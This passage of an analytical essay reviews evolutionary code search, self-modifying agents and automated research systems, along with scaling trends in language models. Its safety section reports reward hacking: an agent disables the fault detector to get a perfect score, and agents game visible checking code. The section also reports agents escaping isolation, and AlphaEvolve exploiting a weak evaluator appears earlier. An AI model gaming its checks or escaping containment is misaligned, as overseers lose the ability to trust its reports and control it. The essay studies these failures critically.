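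The choice of score mattered too. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than the obvious count of touching cylinders, presumably because it also rewarded near misses. AlphaEvolve also exploited weak evaluators. When the researchers let it propose any function for one inequality, it always ended up with an irregular function that the numerical integration evaluated incorrectly, producing impossibly high scores.

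Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had found because of the effort involved. They think it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea, though its results can lead people to one. After AlphaEvolve proposed a complicated Nikodym set in three dimensions, Georgiev and colleagues simplified the approach by hand and found a better construction than either AlphaEvolve's or the previous best. AlphaEvolve's set was a stepping stone in the sense used in the claim about research, although it came from a search with a fixed objective.

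### Two simple baselines

None of this shows how well the same language model would have done without evolutionary search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this with two much simpler methods.

- *Independent sampling* gives the model the same prompt again and again, runs every program it writes, and keeps the best. A full run produced 2,000 programs.
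- *Sequential sampling* starts with 20 programs. For each later generation, it adds to the prompt three programs picked at random from those that ran successfully in the previous one, with their results. It starts afresh after ten generations. Six such rounds made 1,200 programs.

Sequential sampling keeps only a very short history of earlier programs and doesn't favour high-scoring ones when selecting which to show the model. Scores are used only to pick the best program at the end.

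AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so Gideoni and colleagues compared the baselines with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system from Sakana AI that keeps an archive and several separate populations. Each method had a language model budget of $20 per problem and used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, with similar prompts that included little expert advice. The comparison seems fair to ShinkaEvolve, since one of its creators helped with the runs and Gideoni and colleagues adjusted its settings after it did poorly with the defaults.

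The comparison uses nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. The goal in each is to find an object, such as a function or a set of points, that maximizes (↑) or minimizes (↓) a certain number. The AlphaEvolve column gives its published results, which were obtained with an unknown and probably much larger budget.

| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
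|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap ↓ | 0.380927 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
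| Ratio of largest to smallest distance ↓ | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions ↑ | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing ↑ | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve on four. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and AlphaEvolve on two. The baselines finished in one to three hours, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

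The comparison with ShinkaEvolve is a serious problem for the claim that the archive explains the results. However, ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck could have decided some of the comparisons. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that, averaged over the nine problems, sequential sampling had a 73% chance of at least matching ShinkaEvolve's result for $20. On two of the problems, all the methods reached practically the same result, so those problems can't show which method is better.

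The comparison with AlphaEvolve is less damaging than "four of nine" sounds, because on the other five problems sequential sampling fell short of the record that stood before AlphaEvolve. The largest gap is on the kissing number problem, where sequential sampling found 438 spheres and AlphaEvolve found 593. ShinkaEvolve, which has an archive, found only 402, so an archive alone doesn't explain the gap. AlphaEvolve may have needed its larger budget, more expert knowledge in the prompt, or some part of its design that ShinkaEvolve lacks.

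A small change to the information in the prompt could make up for the lack of an archive. In circle packing, independent sampling reached only 2.632 at first. After Gideoni and colleagues added a function that calculates the best radii for fixed centres, 1,000 samples were enough to equal ShinkaEvolve's 2.63598. Such help can also mislead. ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 in all three runs that began with a trivial arrangement of tiny circles, but when it began with a more sensible-looking arrangement in rings, two of the three runs got stuck at a worse result, despite the archive.

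### Changing the formulation

The uncertainty inequality shows how much depends on decisions people make before the search starts. The problem concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Neither can be positive at zero, but each must stay at or above zero beyond some distance from that point. The aim is to minimize the product of the two distances.

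Mathematicians can't search all functions, so they choose a family and search within it. AlphaEvolve used a family from a 2017 paper, whose functions are built from a short sum of standard polynomials. Every method reached 0.3521 with this family. Gideoni and colleagues rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors and allowed about twice as many of them. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines then all reached 0.3482. A search had improved the result from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the new formulation improved it by about twenty times as much.

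Georgiev and colleagues had already obtained a bound lower than 0.3482 by having AlphaEvolve choose the places where a polynomial touches zero, and other mathematicians had announced an even lower one.

| Formulation | Who or what searched it | Bound (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Short sum of polynomials | Mathematicians, 2017 | 0.3523 |
| The same | AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines | 0.3521 |
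| Longer, rescaled sum | ShinkaEvolve and both baselines | 0.3482 |
| Polynomial with 12 chosen double roots | AlphaEvolve | 0.3216 |
| Unpublished work by Cohn, de Laat and Gonçalves | Mathematicians | 0.3102 |

Even with a well-designed archive, a search can't find a function outside the family it covers. Gideoni and colleagues therefore ask how open-ended these systems are if people still have to change the most important part of the problem. AlphaEvolve doesn't produce new problems, so it is not fully open-ended by Stanley and colleagues' standard.

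The time needed to formulate a problem for AlphaEvolve varies widely. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours, though they say they got better with practice. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

The formulation may matter most only on easy problems, where any search soon finds the best available answer. The uncertainty inequality seems to be such a case. On the kissing number, the methods produced very different results, so the search, the prompt or the budget must have mattered as well.

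### Evolved scaffolds and a majority vote

Gideoni and colleagues also tested the methods on designing agent scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times to answer one question. The questions came from AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year in this dataset. Each method selected a scaffold by its score on the 2024 questions, and the 2025 questions served as the final test. The methods were ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and ADAS, an earlier system for designing scaffolds. The researchers compared them with the simple approach of asking the model the same question ten times and taking the most common answer.

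| Scaffold | 2024, first score | 2024, retested | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 26.7% | 25.3% | 16.0% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 34.4% | 29.7% | 25.7% |
| Independent sampling | 35.6% | 26.7% | 24.7% |
| Independent sampling with extra testing | – | 30.7% | 29.0% |
| Majority vote of ten | 32.2% | 37.0% | 28.7% |

The evolved scaffolds lost to the majority vote because the searches had mostly selected ones that had scored well by chance. Each candidate answered the 30 questions three times. If 50 scaffolds all had a true accuracy of 25% and the 90 answers were independent, chance alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, and the best of the 50 would typically score around 35%. The scaffold that independent sampling chose had a first score close to that, but its score fell to 26.7% when the researchers retested it ten times on the same questions.

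Testing the promising scaffolds on more questions before choosing one largely solved the problem, and independent sampling then matched the majority vote. A better evaluator therefore helped more here than a more elaborate search. An archive could even make the problem worse, since a program that enters with a lucky score may become a parent.

In a third test, the methods had 24 hours for each of ten machine learning competitions. Sequential sampling did at least as well as AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six of the ten. Almost none of the programs ran at the first attempt, so both baselines needed an extra step here in which the model repaired its faulty code.

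### Longer runs and other designs

Defenders of evolutionary search can point out that $20 is very little. A large archive may help only after simpler methods have stopped improving, and AlphaEvolve's runs were probably much longer. In the *Nature* news report *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, Gibney (2025) writes that the system took too much computing power to offer freely. Google began selling access to it that December.

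The second autocorrelation inequality is the best example of progress during a long run. A quick experiment with AlphaEvolve gave 0.8962. After two other researchers reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve run for longer. Within a few hours it had found that gradient-based methods work well, and several hours later it reached 0.961. But the solution had also grown from a function with 50 steps to one with 50,000, so the extra time may not explain all of the improvement. No simple baseline was run for the same time with a 50,000-step function.

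*ImprovEvolve*, by Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, has since raised this bound from 0.96102 to 0.96258. Its language model evolves three small routines instead of a complete search program. One creates a starting point, one improves a solution and one disturbs it. A fixed procedure then repeatedly disturbs and improves the solution, so the search can leave a local optimum without keeping a varied collection of solutions. The method also found record packings of 11, 12, 15 and 16 hexagons inside a larger hexagon. These results support exploration as a part of the search, but people designed the exploration procedure and scaled up the evolved program by hand for the autocorrelation record.

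The details of an evolutionary system can matter under equal budgets too. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces an open-source system that beat both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems. The comparison covers only evolutionary systems, so it doesn't show whether simple sampling would have done as well.

Such runs seem to make little use of their archives. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 runs, each with 100 rounds of search, across four systems. The chain of parents from the first program to the best one typically had only six links in mathematics and four in programming contests, far fewer than for the average picture on Picbreeder. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but edits that changed a program's structure, made it faster or brought in an outside library were more likely to raise the score.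 About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

Most of the budget went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program. Exploration requires trying things that fail, so this alone isn't a fault. Tracing only the final program's chain of parents may also understate the archive's contribution, since a prompt can include other programs as inspiration. But re-adding deleted code so often looks more like repetition than a steady accumulation of stepping stones. These runs lasted only 100 rounds, so they can't show what happens in much longer ones.

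### What the archive adds

The archive saves progress, so the model can improve an earlier program instead of starting again, and it preserves variety, so the search doesn't narrow to one approach too early. These studies mostly test the two functions together.

There is fairly good evidence that saving progress helps. AlphaEvolve did worse without it, and sequential sampling did better than independent sampling on average. But sequential sampling got this benefit with only three recent programs in the prompt, so it may not need a large archive, at least in short runs.

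The evidence for variety is weaker. Novikov and colleagues report a benefit from occasionally using a cheap model, and they also report that scoring programs on several measures often improves results on the one that matters. They suggest that programs that do well in different ways give the model more varied ideas. This is plausible and resembles the argument for quality diversity, but they didn't rule out other explanations.

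An archive may also help less when a language model proposes the changes. In the maze experiments, mutations were random, so the search could build on unusual robots only if it kept them. A language model's training data describes many ways to pack circles, and the model may suggest a different one each time. Repeated sampling then supplies some of the variety that an archive would otherwise have to preserve. This advantage should shrink when the useful approach is not in the training data, but those are the problems where open-ended search is supposed to matter most.

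So AlphaEvolve, whose evaluator sets a fixed objective throughout, only modestly supports the claim about methods. A better test would use problems on which simple sampling falls far short, such as the kissing number, and give every method AlphaEvolve's budget, prompt and evaluator. One version would keep a varied archive, another would keep only the best program so far, and a third would use three random programs, as sequential sampling does.

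## Agents that rewrite their own code and automate research

AlphaEvolve improves programs that people ask for but does not modify its own code. Other systems apply the same kind of search to their own code, or try to automate research from first idea to finished paper. These systems come close to the combination of foundation models and open-ended search that Hughes and colleagues recommended.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

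In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, an imaginary program that rewrites any part of itself once it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proof with a test. They start with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model never changes. Each round alters only the program around it:

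1. Pick a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working offspring.
2. Have a separate model read the record of a task that the parent failed and propose one general improvement.
3. Let the parent make that improvement by editing a copy of its own code.
4. Test the offspring on ten programming tasks, and on more if it can still edit code.
5. Add the offspring to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

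If α is an agent's score and n is its number of working offspring, its weight in the draw is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half the tasks and has four offspring gets a selection weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% of the tasks and has no offspring gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to become the next parent. Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it depends only on the number of offspring. Unlike novelty search, the system never measures how much two agents differ.

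After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, up from 20% for the first agent. The best verified open-source agent designed by people solved 51%. Many of the changes were mundane. For example, the first agent could only overwrite whole files, while later ones could replace a single passage. Later agents could also make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

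### What the archive contributed

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed or changed. Polyglot, a second benchmark, consists of exercises in six programming languages.

| Version | Which agent becomes the parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | – | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | Any archived agent, by weighted draw | 50.0% | 38.0% |
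| Greedy | Always the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-modification | Any archived agent, but the first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | The newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive hardly improved, but it is a weak baseline because it had to continue from the newest agent even when that agent was worse than its parent. The greedy version is a fairer comparison because it acts like a plain search for the objective. It finished 10 points behind the full system on one benchmark and 8 on the other. The best SWE-bench agent also had the kind of stepping stones that the deception argument predicts, since two of its ancestors scored below their own parents and the greedy rule would have abandoned that line.

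Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, which limits what the table can show. Those three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which fits scores of 38%, 42% and 42%. All three are well above the greedy version's 30%, so a lucky run of the full system probably doesn't explain the gap. An unlucky greedy run might, though, and with only 50 tasks in the test, the difference between 30% and 38% is four tasks.

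Picking the best of many agents by a noisy score also exaggerates the improvement, as it did with the scaffolds that Gideoni and colleagues tested. The selected agent's score fell from 38% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, while the first agent's stayed at about 14%, so nearly a third of the apparent improvement disappeared.

Zhang and colleagues also gave each version the same number of rounds but not the same budget. A SWE-bench run of the full system cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for the version without an archive or the one without self-modification. They didn't test repeated sampling, the simple method that often matched ShinkaEvolve. The experiment is decent evidence that returning to weaker agents helps, which supports the claim about methods, but it needs several runs of each version at equal cost.

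The improvements transferred unevenly. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved SWE-bench program solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% for the original. On Polyglot, two Claude models gained only about one point each from the evolved program. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better models need less elaborate programs around them, which may limit how long such gains last.

### Successors and Sakana's laboratory

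The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its archive rules and its method of choosing parents fixed. Later systems change other parts of the loop. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes the self-modification procedure itself editable and improves performance in several domains, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, which is a more direct way to look for stepping stones than using the agent's own score. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) evolves its evaluator alongside its agents.

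Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that helped to build the Darwin Gödel Machine, opened a laboratory in June 2026 for recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to build better AI, which then does the same again, according to WinBuzzer's *Sakana AI Opens Lab For Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* sets out a plan in four phases: build models designed for agents, have them do research, let them rewrite the models they run on, and reduce the computing power the method needs so that countries without huge clusters can use it. The company cites ShinkaEvolve, which needed only 150 samples, as a sign that ideas can replace computing power. That example is doubtful because simple sampling has succeeded on similar problems.

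### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, another system that Sakana AI helped to build, automates machine learning research. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system builds an archive of ideas, discards those too close to published work, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. In one mode, people supply working code for a topic, and the system carries out its plan in order. In the other, it writes its own code and explores a branching tree of experiments, continuing from the best result at each stage.

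Lu and colleagues tested the second mode by submitting three papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the test, and the reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, while the other two did not meet the bar. Lu and colleagues then withdrew the successful paper, as planned.

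The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Three papers of average quality would therefore have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³). People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, though they didn't edit the papers. The result shows that a machine can write a passable workshop paper, but Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard. They list naive or underdeveloped ideas among the common failures.

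The system's automated reviewer has a less obvious weakness. Its balanced accuracy on papers from 2025 was 66%, which is the average of its success rates on papers the conference accepted and those it rejected. Human reviewers in an earlier experiment had the same balanced accuracy but made the opposite kind of mistake.

| Reviewer | Rejected papers it would have accepted | Accepted papers it would have rejected |
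|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer | 52% | 17% |
| Human reviewers | 17% | 52% |

This reviewer approves about half of the bad papers it sees, so a system that built on every approved paper would build on those too. That matters because Jeff Clune, a co-author, hopes to see communities of AI scientists whose discoveries build on one another without end, a hope described in UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026).

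A later study, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), examined machine-made ideas more systematically. It had six leading models propose 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers. Another program attempted all of them, and three AI auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models' own top picks matched the auditors' top choice more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the experiment each model had written down first.

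*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' proposals with the papers that researchers later wrote. Where the two differed, experts who didn't know the source judged the models' proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since it includes only human ideas that became papers.

### Research with a score and research without one

Two studies from August 2026 distinguish between finding a method that raises a score and judging an idea before anyone has tested it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents driven by Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30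 minutes and received a score, and the agents shared their results on a forum.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed on three to five benchmarks. They combined these fractions into a score using a geometric mean, so a method that closes 40% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.4, while one that closes 90% on two and none on the third scores zero. The leading methods also beat the untrained models on a benchmark the agents had never seen, for all ten failures.

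For comparison, 28 experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. In a more even comparison, agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets of runs did about equally well.

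The agents succeeded without exploring widely. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used one family of techniques. The variety of ideas fell slightly during the runs while the scores rose. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues then accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. The scores were at least as good as before. In a separate audit of the models' behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. This small test gives mixed evidence on the claim about methods.

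In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This experiment used one AI to improve another's underlying model, which the Darwin Gödel Machine did not attempt.

The agents in these experiments always had a score to follow. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research without such a score. Experienced researchers rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the raters were confident and the ratings differed clearly. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude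 Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the models' results were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models used little computation, so neither gave a considered opinion. The 77% figure also overstates the experts' agreement, because it covers only the pairs that survived the filtering. Before discussion or filtering, their estimated agreement was 53%, barely above chance.

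### The vocabulary gap and the verifier gap

Cao and Yang argue that this contrast arises because AI searches well within a given frame, meaning a set of concepts and a standard of success, but can't yet replace the frame. They divide the problem into a *vocabulary gap*, the difficulty of inventing new concepts and keeping them for later use, and a *verifier gap*, the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping.

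They propose two conditions for a useful new concept. First, it must save more effort across a family of problems than it takes to define. If ten problems each need a 10-line solution, and a 20-line definition cuts each solution to 6 lines, the total falls from 100 lines to 80. With only four problems, the total would rise from 40 lines to 44. Second, the concept must make it possible to solve some problems that could not be solved before with the same search budget.

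The two conditions don't quite fit together. Cao and Yang treat the solution to an unsolved problem as infinitely long, so a concept that makes every problem in the family solvable meets the first condition, however clumsy its definition. Applying that condition only to problems that were already solvable would fix this.

The verifier gap is mild when people know what success would look like but have to wait to find out whether they achieved it, as with a drug that needs years of trials. It is more severe when the standard for judging a new concept depends on that concept. Nobody could have properly scored "entropy" or "gene" by existing measures, because much of their value lay in questions that people couldn't yet ask.

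Cao and Yang rank systems by how much of the frame they can change. DreamCoder, a program in the third row, turns recurring pieces of its solutions into reusable functions.

| Concepts | Evaluator | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None inside the system | A chatbot that answers a question |
| Fixed | Fixed, with repeated attempts | FunSearch, AlphaEvolve |
| Partly extended by the system | Supplied by people | DreamCoder, The AI Scientist |
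| Invented and kept by the system | Revised by the system | None, as of July 2026 |

The evidence for the vocabulary gap is weaker than the table suggests. When an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine gained a tool for replacing a passage of text, its descendants kept the tool and used it on many tasks, and it may have made some of them solvable for the first time. The tool could therefore meet both of Cao and Yang's conditions, even though programmers have had search-and-replace for decades, because the conditions test whether a concept is useful to a system, not whether it is new to the world. For the stronger claim, Cao and Yang rely on a thought experiment about whether a model with no mathematical training would invent "number" after seeing five apples and seven chairs. They say no current system does this, but they report no test.

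The verifier gap fits the cases better. Chen and colleagues' agents did well when they had a score to follow, models did poorly at choosing between proposals, and The AI Scientist's reviewer was too lenient. But these cases show at most the mild form of the gap. The proposals in *TASTE* used existing concepts, and expert opinion already provided a standard for judging them, which the models didn't match.

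The severe form of the verifier gap also affects people, who have no reliable way to recognise an important concept in advance. Science keeps ideas alive until uses for them appear, and an archive can do the same. The Huxley-Gödel Machine already judges an agent partly by its descendants, although it still scores them on a fixed benchmark. The gap may therefore reflect a shortage of time and of varied later uses more than AI systems' lack of a human faculty. Cao and Yang's argument gives only limited support to the claim about requirements. It describes something that AI systems had not clearly done by mid-2026, but doesn't show that they would have to do it to surpass people.

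### The safety objection

Critics object that such systems are designed to produce results people can't foresee, while safety checks cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, a self-improving system could make a flaw worse with every generation, and its code could become too complicated for people to follow. Cao and Yang add that a system that can revise its own evaluator might drift from its original purpose.

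Defenders reply that people can steer a system without predicting what it will do. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, allowed them to change only their own code, and kept a traceable record of every change. They also suggest making safety part of the score and adding a component that can stop the rest of the system and that agents can't edit.

Limiting what a system can do is the stronger part of this reply. AlphaGo's Move 37 was surprising, but AlphaGo could only place stones on a board. Isolating coding agents also limits what they can do, unless they escape, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

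Steering through the score is less dependable, because it needs an evaluator that agents can't fool. In a side experiment by Zhang and colleagues, one agent earned a perfect score by disabling detection of the fault it was supposed to fix, and agents gamed the score more often when they could see the checking code. Chen and colleagues used a monitor that found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. None of those methods became a reported result, but the researchers say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Sakana AI also reports changes that pass benchmarks and then fail in use. It promises to publish negative results and use verifiable safeguards, but gives no details of the safeguards.

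Neither kind of steering helps much when agents produce research findings that people will act on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even well-meaning agents could produce safety research with errors that neither they nor human reviewers notice, leading people to trust an unsafe system. Isolating the agents would not prevent this, because the harm comes from people believing the findings.

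The argument that people can steer these systems is also stronger for the original Darwin Gödel Machine than for its successors. Its agents could not edit the benchmark, the archive rules or the way the system chose parents, so people could use those parts to control it. *Hyperagents* lets the system change how it modifies itself, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluator during the search. Both changes may make the search more open-ended, but they leave fewer fixed parts that people can use to control it.

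## Large language models as a test of the claim

Developers built the language models inside these self-modifying agents by choosing a measure in advance, such as how well a model predicts the next word, and using more and more computing power to improve it. No other approach has advanced AI as far, so language models are the strongest counterexample to the view that progress depends mainly on open-ended exploration.

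### Two fixed objectives

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69. In the later stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems that a program can check. It typically earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

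The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining. On this account, the new abilities came from doing roughly the same thing at larger scales, without scientific breakthroughs. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the company's whole development process as "building a hill-climbing machine". Hill climbing is the method that left the program with the ten-setting dial stuck at setting 2. Large networks seem to get stuck much less often, probably because some change to their billions of adjustable numbers nearly always lowers the loss.

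However, next-word prediction does not directly measure the abilities developers wanted, such as writing programs and answering questions. The success of pretraining shows that improving a fixed measure can produce abilities outside it, but not that a search aimed directly at those abilities would have found them. Reinforcement learning is a more direct test because it rewards the abilities themselves.

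### Compute, data and algorithms

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It fits an equation that predicts a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from its training compute, release period and developer. It attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

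The equation predicts the log-odds of a score s, ln(s/(1 − s)), which rise by 0.79 with each tenfold increase in compute. Compute for the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, which adds 2.9. Techniques shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, which adds 0.7. A model that scored 20% would therefore reach about 82% through the extra compute alone, or 33% through the shared techniques alone.

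The 5,000-fold figure probably exaggerates growth at the frontier, because the early leader in the data is Llama 2 70B, even though GPT-4, a stronger model, was already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, or 25-fold over two years. With that figure, compute contributes about one and a half times as much as shared techniques, rather than about four times as much. This is close to the older estimate in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* that algorithms contributed roughly half as much as compute.

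Algorithms and data look more important when researchers measure how much less compute is needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that this compute falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold, and suggests that most of the fall may come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by training combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their models were small and their benchmarks fairly easy, so the ratio may differ for frontier models.

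A few algorithmic changes seem to have mattered far more than the rest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over the LSTM, an older kind of network for processing text. Replacing it with the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and amount of data contributed 3.7. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the gain depend on logarithms. The transformer accounts for 72% (ln 352 / ln 3,360), the better balance for 16%, and all other changes for the remaining 12%. These shares are rough because the results come from experiments on tiny models, extrapolated to compute budgets at least 100,000 times larger.

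The estimates disagree on many points, but they all suggest that frontier models improved largely because developers put more compute and better data into a few methods, and less because they kept inventing new kinds of algorithms.

### The forecast of a plateau

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues predicted that improvement from passive data "by scaling alone" would soon plateau, partly because high-quality text might run out. For about a year they seemed to be right. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining as GPT-4, but OpenAI quietly retired it. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later training. But it reports that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google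 gained significantly from more pretraining, so the apparent plateau may have been specific to OpenAI.

Figures published in late 2026 count against the forecast. OpenAI released the losses of 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast, at 0.156 a year. Reinforcement learning can't explain the change, because researchers measure the loss before that stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan also published a falling loss curve for Anthropic's models. Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's figures as confirmation of the claim in the title *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

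That seems right about pretraining, but the forecast was about passive data and scaling alone. Developers now filter their text heavily and add text written by other models. If a model's own output is checked, selected and used for training, the data is no longer passive in the sense that Hughes and colleagues meant. The loss curves don't separate the effect of such data from the effect of more compute. The forecast has failed if it meant that pretraining would stop delivering gains. A stricter reading is almost impossible to test because no leading developer relies on scaling alone.

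Test scores show no plateau either, but they combine every source of progress. FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. The best score on its top level, Tier 4, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

Comparing two older models gives a better idea of how much came from passive data. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If Lorica's scores are from the same index, as they probably are, 22 of the 39 points gained since GPT-4o came without better pretraining. The other 17 came from pretraining and later training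 together. The index has no natural unit, but pretraining seems to account for less than half of this gain.

Hughes and colleagues named reinforcement learning as one path to an open-ended system, so they deserve some credit for this if reinforcement learning makes a model explore.

### Whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions

GRPO, a widely used method, works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
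2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. Each answer gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

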